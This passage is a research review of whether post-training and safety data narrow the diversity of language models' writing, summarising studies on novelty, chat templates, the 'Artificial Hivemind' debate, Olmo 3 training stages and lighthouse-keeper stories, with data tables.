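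$$\text{novelty} = \frac{2 \times \text{originality} \times \text{quality}}{\text{originality} + \text{quality}}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of originality and quality, which is low if either one is low. A text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores 0.18.

They compared the OLMo-7B base model with its Instruct version on 250 prompts for each of three tasks. They gave the base model five examples before each prompt. The originality figures below are for runs of five.

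| Task | Quality, base | Quality, Instruct | Originality, base | Originality, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a simple children's story | 0.766 | 0.852 | 0.374 | 0.422 |
| Writing one line of poetry | 0.394 | 0.617 | 0.413 | 0.705 |
| Solving a problem with everyday objects | 0.458 | 0.620 | 0.520 | 0.559 |

Both parts of the novelty score rose on every task, so the gain did not come from quality alone. This conflicts with Lu and colleagues' finding that aligned models scored lower on the Creativity Index. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the reference text may explain the difference, since they searched the model's own training data and Lu and colleagues searched a large collection of web text. The tasks also differed. Padmakumar and colleagues saw the largest gain when models followed an instruction to write a single line of poetry, which is close to the material in instruction-tuning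 data.

The result comes from one pair of models and concerns individual texts. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the test could not detect a model that gives the same answer every time. The study is good evidence that post-training need not make a model copy more, but it provides little evidence on whether the model's stories resemble one another.

### Several answers in one

Another objection is that standard diversity measures capture variety across a model's answers but not within a single answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that an aligned model often puts into one answer what a base model spreads over several. In terms they borrow from earlier work, a model has distributional pluralism if different views appear across its answers, and Overton pluralism if a single answer presents a range of reasonable views.

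Lake and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, such as requests for advice, taking five answers per question. On the controversial questions, the average overlap in vocabulary between answers rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, which looks like a loss of diversity. But answers also grew from an average of 37 words to 412. Most of the base model's answers argued for yes or no, while the chat model much more often presented both sides.

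They then checked whether the chat model had dropped anything useful. GPT-4 rated how helpful a base answer was and how fully a chat answer to the same open-ended question covered its content. Most base answers with content missing from the chat answer were unhelpful, and the helpful ones usually added little.

This account works well for questions and advice, and it also applies to some creative requests. Someone who asks for premises for a lighthouse story may be better served by one list of eight than by eight separate replies. But a finished story needs a single ending, in which the keeper either forgives his brother or doesn't. A version that tried to include every ending would be a different and probably worse story.

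Lake and colleagues also showed that a base model, given suitable examples and hints about content, can imitate an aligned one closely. Its answers were as similar to the aligned model's answers as those were to one another. The base model therefore seems able to produce what the aligned model can. But it doesn't follow that the aligned model can produce what the base model can, which a writer using the aligned model also needs.

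### The effect of the chat template

Some of the difference comes from how researchers present the prompt. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five post-trained models the same tasks both inside the full chat template and as bare instructions. They sampled ten responses to each of 512 prompts per dataset, at a temperature of 1.0, and measured the mean embedding distance. The table shows two of their three story datasets.

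| Model | Reddit prompts, template | Reddit prompts, bare | Short everyday stories, template | Short everyday stories, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi 3.5 mini Instruct | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

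The bare instruction gave more variety than the full template in all 15 story comparisons, and in 41 of 45 comparisons overall. Yun and colleagues also tried partial templates. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little. Plain labels for the user and the assistant gave more variety than the full template, but less than no labels. With the template, the model's token entropy was already lower in the first steps of an answer, so the range of likely answers narrowed early.

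A study that uses the template only for the aligned model will therefore overstate the difference between the two sets of weights. The template can't account for the whole difference, though, because Mohammadi found a loss of variety in two experiments that used no template for either model. In Yun and colleagues' own results, the Tulu SFT model with a template was more varied on the Reddit prompts than any of the other four models without one. The models differ in many ways, and those differences matter at least as much as the format.

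The template affects answers because post-training teaches the model to respond in a certain way when the template's markers appear, so it is not really a separate explanation from training. Removing the markers partly switches off this learned behavior, which shows that an aligned model's weights still allow more variety than it normally displays. Some of that variety may be unwanted, since a model without the template may also drift off the task, as a base model does.

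### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim about uniform output, which they called the "Artificial Hivemind". They argued that language models repeat themselves and one another so much that they threaten human creativity in the long term. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three of their main arguments, partly using the original model responses.

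In the original study's main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the responses and weavers in 13.6 per cent, behind sculptors and pickpockets. There were also many rarer comparisons, such as glaciers and candles. In 2,150 responses from the original study, rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent and weavers in only 3.3 per cent.

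The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but correcting it hardly makes the models look more inventive. In 132 of the 750 new responses, a model listed several metaphors, much like the answers Lake and colleagues describe, and these lists supplied most of the rare comparisons. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of different comparisons fell from 6.2 to 1.9. The choice of time as the topic also favoured the original claim, because time was the least varied of 12 topics when Schaeffer and colleagues measured variety within each model.

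Their second criticism applies to embedding measures generally. Jiang and colleagues treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Their baseline was pairs of responses to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11, and any two answers on the same topic would easily exceed that. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2 per cent of same-prompt pairs did, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts implied.

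It is also unclear how varied people's answers would have been. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and human writers might use it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. They also had no comparison with base models, because all 15 of their new models were finished commercial assistants. The dispute is therefore about how uniform aligned models are, and it doesn't show how much of that uniformity came from post-training.

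### Variety from a reworded prompt

Jiang and colleagues concluded that the remedy had to come from training, after a sampling method meant to increase diversity had little effect. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about other remedies, and that this method had never been shown to increase diversity. They tried five rewordings of the metaphor prompt, including one asking the model to avoid clichés and one telling it to reject whatever metaphor most models would choose.

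All five rewordings raised diversity on most measures. The most effective one cast the model as a poet known for surprising images. It raised the effective rank of each model's responses, roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary, from 17.4 to 28.9. For all the models' responses together, effective rank rose from 43.7 to 120.2.

The gain in ideas was much less certain. Claude Fable 5 also sorted responses by their central idea. Under the two strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of the responses Claude could classify to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The share of responses Claude could not classify roughly doubled, from 20 per cent to between 39 and 45 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test quality, so these may have been original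 metaphors or confused ones.

Thennal D K and Hatzel found that rewording the prompt helped less with stories. When Padmakumar and colleagues asked OLMo-7B-Instruct directly for novelty, the originality of its children's stories rose from 0.422 to 0.447, but their quality fell from 0.852 to 0.780. Raising the base model's temperature also lowered quality, and novelty improved at first but then fell as the text deteriorated. Verbalized sampling is the most encouraging exception, though it usually lowered story quality somewhat.

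A prompt that rules out a river metaphor changes the whole answer, because a metaphor contains one main choice. But a story involves many linked choices, so a model told to avoid its usual plot can change the setting and the names and still end with the same reconciliation.

### Letting both models write

Wang and colleagues recovered variety by having a base model and its aligned version write the same text together. A simple rule determines which model supplies each token. Under one such rule, the base model supplies the next token whenever the probability of its most likely token is below a threshold, and the aligned model supplies it otherwise. After "The keeper climbed the spiral", the base model might assign nearly all the probability to "staircase", so the aligned model continues. After "Inside the lamp he found", many words are plausible, so the base model continues. Raising the threshold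 means the base model writes more of the text.

Other rules assign tokens by type. One gives punctuation and formatting to the aligned model, and another gives it function words such as "and" or "if", on the theory that these maintain the style while variety comes from content words. Combining rules of both kinds worked best. The models can switch only between words, because switching mid-word could produce a misspelling.

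Wang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on short requests, dialogue and creative writing. Each method they compared has a setting, such as temperature, that can increase diversity but lower quality, so they compared the methods across the full range of settings instead of at a single one. Their best rule scored 21.3 per cent higher than the strongest rival method on a combined measure of diversity and quality, and human evaluations supported the result.

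This method works in practice, but its success is evidence against the idea that the base model's variety is mostly noise. If it were, giving the base model control at the points where a text could go many ways should have damaged quality about as fast as it added variety. But some of what the base model contributed was both different and good. The recovered variety also came from the base model, so the method doesn't show that the aligned model still has it. Users of commercial assistants usually can't try the method, because few developers release the underlying base models.

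### The part of the loss that remains

These objections give reason to doubt the size of the largest reported losses. For example, when Wang and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with its aligned version, the base model's answers had more distinct meanings but far lower quality scores, so some of the extra meanings were probably failed answers. In other studies, differences in chat format may add to the measured loss.

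But the removal of junk output can't explain why preference-tuned models write less varied *valid* programs, and it poorly explains a preference for the number 7. It also can't explain how Chung and colleagues trained a model to write far more varied stories than GPT-4o with only slightly lower quality scores. The remaining loss is a narrower range of good answers to an ordinary request for a single piece of writing. Different prompts can widen that range, more reliably for metaphors and lists than for plots.

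The size of this remaining loss in fiction is uncertain. Researchers would need an equivalent of the test on valid programs that compares only the coherent stories from each model, in the same format and at similar lengths. The size also matters for the question of causes. Helpfulness tuning is partly meant to remove failed answers, so only the narrowing among good stories needs a further explanation, and harmlessness training could have contributed to it.

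## Whether range is lost where training has little to do with harm

A model post-trained without safety data should keep most of its range if harmlessness training causes most of the narrowing, but lose range if post-training narrows models in general. Training on summaries, mathematics and code offers a rough test, because researchers know what it rewards and very little of it concerns harm.

### Summaries and mathematics

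In an early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared models after SFT with models after RLHF on tasks that included summarizing Reddit posts. People supplied the preferences for that task by choosing the better of two summaries, not by judging harm. RLHF still made a model's summaries of the same post more alike. As Karouzos and colleagues note, it also lowered diversity across different inputs.

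The models in that study are long out of date, and summaries leave much less room for variety than stories do, since two good summaries of one post ought to be similar. Even so, later researchers have treated the loss as an ordinary side effect of RLHF. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a bonus for novelty to the usual reward. In tests on Reddit summaries and general instructions, this raised diversity scores by 6 to 18 per cent over ordinary RLHF, depending on the model.

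SFT can also narrow a model, even without preference data. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared checkpoints with different amounts of SFT on mathematics problems. The moderately trained model had a token entropy of 0.184 and solved 15.2 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. Training until the loss was almost zero cut the entropy to 0.024 but raised the success rate only to 15.8 per cent. The gain from allowing several attempts fell from 15.3 to 11.2 percentage points, which suggests that the heavily trained model's attempts had become more alike. A third checkpoint, trained less than either, had the highest entropy (0.281) but gained less from extra attempts than the moderately trained one, so high entropy is not the same as useful variety.

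Researchers have disagreed about which training stage reduces diversity most. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured diversity after each step of a controlled pipeline. They found that SFT and the reward-based step had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of finished outputs. Karouzos and colleagues cite them as attributing the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found the steepest drop at DPO when models wrote stories. They recovered a modest part of the loss by bringing the tuned model's word choices closer to the base model's. These findings need not contradict one another, since the pipelines used different data and the models were tested on different tasks.

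### Three training routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the data from that of the method. They measured 13 Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summarization, code, mathematics, contested questions and stories. The models were the base model, three Think checkpoints (after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning), the three corresponding Instruct checkpoints, and six RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

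The table shows how much the mean embedding distance changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The figure of −38 for Instruct compares it with the base model, but Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity. This second round of SFT therefore raised diversity from 38 to 62 per cent of the base level, even though its data included about 110,000 safety prompts. Those prompts may still have reduced diversity while the rest of the mixture increased it by more.

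Karouzos and colleagues think the difference comes from the sources of the answers. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the answers in the Think data, while the Instruct data drew on more sources, including several GPT models. A model trained on the output of two similar models would learn the patterns they share. This explanation is plausible and has nothing to do with harm. But the Instruct data also left out the written reasoning, and any second round of training might weaken the patterns learned in the first. The comparison shows that diversity varied with the data, but not which feature of the data was responsible.

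Diversity stayed low across the tasks when Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning, although accuracy fell sharply on hard problems. Stories were a partial exception, as their mean embedding distance rose by 0.046.

DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little diversity left before DPO. But DPO made Think slightly more diverse on three mathematics and code tasks, and it did the same for Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These increases are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the first view, on which preference tuning must reduce variety.

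The clearest loss from a training stage without safety data in these results came from Instruct's final stage, where reinforcement learning removed 37 per cent of the base model's diversity on GSM8K. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the reward pushed the model toward the most common correct method. On these problems, though, most users want the right answer and don't mind getting it the same way every time.

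The type of reward also mattered in the RL-Zero models. On average, those trained on checkable instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity, while those trained on code kept 88 per cent. On the code tasks alone, models trained on code kept 90 per cent, while the model with a general reward kept 100 per cent. A test that a program either passes or fails seems to leave fewer acceptable answers than a rule about format.

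The RL-Zero models lost little diversity, but they also learned much less than Think. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. Their stories beat the base model's only about half the time, as one would expect if their storytelling had hardly changed. A model that still writes like the base model would keep its diversity, so the RL-Zero figure doesn't establish that SFT and DPO, or the safety data in them, cause nearly all the loss.

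### Removed errors and real narrowing

The stories became much less varied. By the Vendi score, 16 stories from the base model amounted to 6.9 effectively different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. The Think model's wording, however, became more varied over the same training.

The finished models' stories also beat the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Karouzos and colleagues describe the stories as better, but with formulaic variation. However, a win rate that high suggests some of the base model's 6.9 effective stories differed only in how they failed.

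For six tasks with checkable answers, the study separates real narrowing from the diversity lost by removing errors. It measures diversity among all 16 outputs, then among only the correct ones. Suppose that after training, the mean distance falls from 0.30 to 0.12 among all outputs and from 0.20 to 0.11 among correct ones. The total loss is 0.18, and half of it, 0.09, is real narrowing. The other half comes from removing errors.

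The real share ranged from 83 per cent for following checkable instructions to less than 10 per cent for one set of programming problems. It was 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics and 38 per cent for another set of programming problems. So the claim that post-training only removes bad outputs is nearly right for some tasks and mostly wrong for others.

These shares could be too low. The second measure needs at least two correct outputs per prompt, so it leaves out the prompts on which the base model nearly always failed. The base model's score among correct outputs therefore comes disproportionately from easier problems, where there may be only one obvious method. The embeddings can also miss differences in code. Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs and found that Think's solutions were much more uniform than the embedding scores implied.

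None of this gives a figure for fiction, because a story has no correct answer to check against. Real shares ran from under 10 to 83 per cent on the checkable tasks, so applying any one of them to stories would be guesswork. The logical measure doesn't settle the question either. It stayed above 1 for stories from Think (1.12) and Instruct (1.02), which Karouzos and colleagues take to mean that the narratives remained logically distinct. But its classifier learned from single sentences, and the method compares two stories sentence by sentence in order. A story that opens with a sunny morning and one that opens with a storm may count as contradictory even if the same things happen in both.

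### Evenness within stories

Embedding distances between whole stories show little about what changes inside them. *Narrative Flattening* examined these internal changes by having models finish stories that people had written. It used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 that recruited writers wrote in workshops and 100 from a self-publishing website. For each story, four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model received the first 40, 60, 80 or 90 per cent and wrote five continuations, which the study compared with the original ending.

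One measure was how evenly a story moves from topic to topic. The study embedded each sentence, measured the distance between neighbouring sentences, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean:

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

The score measures how unevenly a writer changes subject, regardless of the average size of the changes. It is 0 when every sentence shifts the subject by the same amount, and high when the writer stays on one subject for several sentences and then changes it abruptly. A second measure was the variance of writing style across stories, using embeddings designed to ignore content. The table gives the results for the *New Yorker* stories.

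| Text | Unevenness of theme | Variance of style, relative to human |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.105 | 1.00 |
| Base | 0.096 | 6.03 |
| SFT | 0.089 | 0.84 |
| DPO | 0.081 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 0.52 |

The final model moved through its topics slightly faster than the human writers, as measured by the average distance between neighbouring sentences. But it no longer alternated between staying on a topic for a long time and turning suddenly to another.

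Because the human stories come from many authors and each model is a single author, the study also compared the five continuations that each model wrote for the same opening. Their variance in style also fell, to 0.83 of the base model's level after SFT and to about 0.4 after the later stages.

The models also lost range across prompts, becoming much less sensitive to the story they were continuing. The human *New Yorker* stories differed greatly in style from the other two collections, but the final model wrote continuations for all three in almost the same style.

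A classifier assigned each sentence an emotion, and the changes there bear more directly on harm.

| Share of sentences in *New Yorker* continuations | Human | Base | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

*Narrative Flattening* claims that post-training moved the model past the human level and left it further away than the base model had been. The figures show that it passed the human level, but not that it ended further away. The base model was itself unlike the human writers. Its stories had 27 percentage points more conflict than theirs, and the final model's had 12.5 points less. Surprise also ended closer to the human level than it had started, and the neutral share was 16 points off both before and after post-training.

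Training that steers a model away from harm would be expected to cause the large fall in conflict, but it gives no obvious reason for surprise and curiosity to fall as well. The model seems to have become calmer more than kinder. Warmth, sadness and loss stayed comparatively stable from SFT onward, whereas a simple preference for pleasant text should have produced more warmth and less sadness.

The same calming appeared in three other model families, represented by Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, for which the study compared only the base and instruction-tuned versions. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell for every model on every collection of stories. For the *New Yorker* openings, it fell from 55–68 per cent to 33–39 per cent, close to the human figure of about 41 per cent. Theme also became more even in all three families, but the changes in style were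 less consistent.

The base model received the raw opening of each story, while the later checkpoints received it in a chat template with an instruction to continue. This change of format may account for part of the largest drop in style variance, from 6.03 to 0.84, which happened between the base model and SFT. The SFT and DPO checkpoints used the same template and instruction, so the further drop from 0.84 to 0.49, though much smaller, is better evidence that training narrowed the model.

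Khoriaty and colleagues found a similar sequence in OLMo 2 7B using Decan, their measure of how unpredictable a response remains when a scoring model is given the other responses. They collected ten responses per prompt at each stage. The table gives the average scores on two sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
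| NoveltyBench (open-ended requests) | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for 76 per cent of the total loss on the first set and 63 per cent on the second, but the prompts also changed from raw text to a chat template at that step. The smaller drop at DPO came without such a change, and Khoriaty and colleagues had predicted it before running the test. However, they limited each response to 100 tokens, enough for a story's opening but not its plot, and most of the prompts didn't ask for fiction.

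*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026), however, concludes that alignment doesn't move models' style further from human writing. Mahapatra counted 24 features, such as bullet points and the phrase "delve into", in 1,000 outputs per model. Base models already used many of these features at rates very different from those in human text, and Mahapatra found no statistically significant increase in this divergence in four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models.

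The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The average divergence rose in three of the four pairs, in one case to about 13 times the base model's level, but the tests were too imprecise to distinguish even that from chance. The non-significant result therefore doesn't show that there is no effect. The features also measure how far a model's habits depart from human ones, and a model could overuse bullet points and still have a wide range of ideas.

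### Elias and the lighthouse keepers

Another way to look for the cause is to pick something that models repeat and search the training data for it. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, had four models write 20,000 stories in response to bare requests such as "Write a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo Think model. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. Three of the words are names (Elias, Mara and Elara), one is "lighthouse", and the other seven are occupations, such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian. More than half of the stories included a lighthouse, and 56 per cent of Claude's were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

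The name "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories, compared with 2.7 in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels and 4.0 in fiction from OLMo 3's pretraining data. In stories from the post-training data, the rate was 52.7, much higher than in human fiction but still far lower than in the models' own stories.

Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, of which only 3,053, just under 4 per cent, contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0 per cent of stories in the SFT data to 8.0 per cent of preferred stories in the DPO data and 10.9 per cent of stories in the reinforcement-learning data. Something must have made the model usually write like this small minority of stories.

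Preference tuning could do this even if raters had no strong preference for lighthouses. Suppose a model starts out using one of the 11 words in 3.9 per cent of its stories and ends up using one in 88.3 per cent. The odds of using one have risen from 0.04 to 7.5, a factor of nearly 190. Under the formula for the optimum, with β at 0.1, this increase requires a reward difference of about 0.52. Raters with that preference would choose a story containing one of these words over another story 63 per cent of the time. Typicality bias is one possible source of such a preference.

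This only illustrates how large an effect a moderate preference can have. The 88.3 per cent comes from all four models combined, and a model's output before preference tuning may not match its training data. The training requests also differed, as many asked for fan fiction about particular characters, where a lighthouse keeper called Elias is unlikely to appear. The fairest comparison would use only training stories written for requests as open as "Write a story", and the 11 words might be much more common in those. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more detailed prompts but give no figures.

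These stories were most concentrated in a safety dataset, WildGuardMix, which pairs harmful and harmless requests with suitable answers. Of its 101 stories, 23 (22.8 per cent) used at least one of the 11 words. A dataset for following several instructions at once had almost the same share, about 337 of 1,650 stories (20.4 per cent). With only 101 stories in WildGuardMix, the difference could easily be chance. If the model learned these words from the examples themselves, the instruction-following data had many more examples containing them.

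Harmlessness training could also have led models to write about the lighthouse in another way. Much of the fiction in the post-training data involves copyrighted characters, crude humour or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment teaches models to avoid these stories and prefer the safest ones, but they leave the question to future work. If they are right, harmlessness training could have favoured Elias by making other stories less likely, even if it contained few stories about him.

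Avoidance alone would produce this result only if the model ruled out about 96 per cent of all the stories in the data, so that the 3,053 stories made up 88.3 per cent of what remained. Lighthouse stories don't dominate the generic fiction in the data, so a model that only avoided anything risky would still have thousands of other harmless stories to imitate. The result also seems to require a preference among harmless stories, which could come from helpfulness tuning.

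### The safety data in the mixtures

Safety data made up about 5 per cent of Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT prompts and 10 per cent of its DPO pairs, by Ettinger and colleagues' count. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the recipe, lists the three datasets the safety data came from.

| Dataset | SFT prompts | DPO pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,957 | 2,203 |
| WildGuardMix | 49,373 | 12,037 |
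| WildJailbreak | 49,965 | 12,431 |

These counts don't measure how much each kind of pair affects stories. The mixture also contains about 24,000 pairs on Python algorithms, which may hardly affect how the model writes fiction. Training the model to avoid violent or sexual text could affect many stories, but the safety pairs might also matter very little if the model learns to treat harmful requests differently and otherwise writes as before.

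Comparing the training stages doesn't show whether safety data or preference tuning reduces diversity. In the Instruct line, the safety share doubles from SFT to DPO, and diversity falls by 23 percentage points at DPO. But preference tuning also begins at that stage, so either could explain the drop. *Narrative Flattening* has a similar limitation, acknowledging that it didn't examine the training mixtures closely enough to attribute the changes to particular data.

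The reinforcement-learning stage is more informative because it used no safety data. But the model had already been trained on safety data during SFT and DPO, and the reinforcement-learning stage changed diversity little on average. For stories, most of the loss happened earlier, when training included both safety data and other data.

Retraining without the safety data would help settle the question. Filtering out that data is feasible. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) took Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT data and removed the WildGuardMix examples and all replies that opened with a refusal, before adding its own safety data.

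## What harmlessness training does when it is trained or measured separately

No published study appears to have retrained a model without its safety data and compared the stories the two versions write. A few studies have trained harmlessness as a separate objective, or added safety data to a known training recipe, and measured something close to diversity. The earliest studies used models that are long out of date, so they are mainly useful for showing how harmlessness training can make replies repetitive and when it doesn't.

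### Stock replies and toxic text

When Bai and colleagues trained models on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, some early versions gave the same exaggerated replies to any even slightly sensitive question. Using more helpfulness prompts during training reduced the problem. The harmlessness data may have contributed, because it showed in detail what to avoid but included few good answers to dangerous requests. A model can easily score well on such data with a stock reply that commits to nothing. However, they observed this with sensitive questions in conversation and did not study fiction.

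Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried to discourage harmful text during pretraining instead. They trained very small models (124 million parameters) on 3.32 billion tokens and used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity. In their most successful method, they put a marker before each sentence to show whether its score was acceptable. The model still learned from the toxic sentences, but the researchers then prompted it with the "good" marker when generating text. Average toxicity fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Some of the methods slightly lowered the entropy of the models' words, but none caused a collapse.

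Nothing in this training taught the models to refuse, so the result suggests that a model can avoid one kind of harmful text without giving a stock reply. The result is limited because the models wrote unprompted fragments of at most 128 tokens, and "toxic" meant rude or disrespectful. A murder described in polite language would not have counted as toxic.

### Separate models for harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines

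In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) came closer to a direct comparison. They trained separate versions of one base model, LLaMA 7B, to be harmless, to be helpful and to write good story outlines.

The method needs no human judgements. For each prompt, a base model writes one answer after a description such as "harmless response" and another after "harmful response". Training treats the first answer as better and otherwise works like ordinary RLHF. For the outlines, one pair of descriptions contrasted "interesting twists and turns" with a "very generic outline". Other pairs contrasted good formatting with bad, and following the premise with not following it.

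Yang and colleagues compared this method with two others. In one, a language model judged pairs of answers generated from the same prompt. The other was plain SFT on the answers to the positive descriptions. To measure diversity, they computed distinct-2, as a percentage, on 10,000 words of output from each model.

| Training | Harmlessness prompts | Helpfulness prompts | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
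| None (base model) | 74.0 | 76.5 | 79.0 |
| Contrasting descriptions, data from a 7B model | 42.5 | 80.9 | 72.8 |
| Contrasting descriptions, data from a 30B model | 68.8 | 80.9 | 74.6 |
| Pairs judged by a 7B model | 77.2 | 80.9 | 74.3 |
| SFT on positive answers, data from a 7B model | 67.4 | 74.5 | 72.5 |

The fall from 74.0 to 42.5 in the second row can't show that harmlessness training reduces diversity on other kinds of prompts, because Yang and colleagues give no diversity scores for the harmlessness model on story outlines or ordinary requests for help. The row seems to match the harmlessness view's prediction, with a large loss from harmlessness training and a small gain from helpfulness training, but each column describes different models answering different prompts.

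They attribute that fall to refusals, often correct ones, that repeat the same wording. The measure exaggerates this repetition because it uses only the first 20 words of each reply, where apologies appear. It also pools replies to different prompts, so a model that refuses a hundred different criminal requests in the same words scores badly, even though few users would want the wording to vary.

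The loss also depended heavily on the training data. When a 30-billion-parameter model wrote the pairs, distinct-2 fell only to 68.8, and the resulting model was about as harmless. GPT-4 judged its replies less harmful than the base model's in 78.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 82.8 per cent for the repetitive version. Human raters slightly favoured the less repetitive version, at 5.59 against 5.44 on a scale where 4.5 is a tie. Both versions used the same starting model and kind of training, so most of the repetition wasn't necessary for harmlessness.

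The outline column is more relevant to fiction, though the outline task did not involve harmlessness. Distinct-2 fell by 4 to 7 points under every method, even though one of the goals was to make the outlines interesting. Measured with GPT-3, outlines from the contrasting-descriptions method were slightly *less* predictable than the base model's. So individual outlines may have become a little more original while the set became less varied in wording. But the first 20 words cover little more than the opening of an outline, and the base model often got the format wrong, which may have inflated its score.

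Yang and colleagues' main harmlessness data also encouraged helpfulness, through descriptions such as "harmless, helpful response". When they removed every mention of helpfulness, the model's replies were often unrelated to the conversation. In the main experiment, they had also left out many references to politeness, because when these were included the model quickly learned to begin most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry".

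In the other experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model judged the pairs after reading worked examples that dealt only with harm. The trained model collapsed towards one reply, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure how I can help with that." It gave almost the same words to someone asking about breaking into a storage shed and to someone who had just mentioned flying from Los Angeles to Atlanta. The second reply is a clear case of harmlessness training affecting responses to harmless messages, but the evidence is a handful of printed examples from a model trained on an unusually one-sided objective. Developers of assistants normally mix in a great deal of helpfulness data.

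### Safety preferences in a general recipe

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) used such a mixture in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They followed the general set-up of Kirk and colleagues' earlier study of RLHF but added safety preferences. They started with a LLaMA 7B model that had been through SFT on ordinary instructions, with no safety data. They then trained it with four kinds of preference tuning on 9,686 instruction examples and 10,796 safety examples. Safety data made up just over half of this mixture, compared with about 10 per cent of Olmo 3 Instruct's DPO pairs.

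The four methods were PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO. PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm most often used for RLHF, ORPO combines preference tuning with SFT, and KTO learns from answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. Janiak and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and averaged three diversity scores, based on embeddings, logical relations and n-grams. The SFT model scored 0.469 and the others scored between 0.459 and 0.485 on new prompts from the same source as the instruction data, at a temperature of 1.0.

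The embedding distances differed more. The table shows their average over four sets of harmless prompts. It also shows the average share of harmful prompts across three sets that each model wrongly answered, according to a judging model.

| Model | Embedding distance, harmless prompts | Harmful prompts wrongly answered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.282 | 56% |
| PPO | 0.279 | 8% |
| DPO | 0.264 | 5% |
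| KTO | 0.240 | 22% |
| ORPO | 0.289 | 32% |

The models that learned best to refuse did not lose the most diversity, which suggests that learning to refuse does not narrow a model's answers in general. PPO cut harmful answers from 56 to 8 per cent with almost no loss of diversity, while the KTO model learned less about refusing and lost the most. Four methods are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways. Still, this is the best evidence available that training on a lot of safety data can leave the variety of answers to harmless prompts nearly intact.

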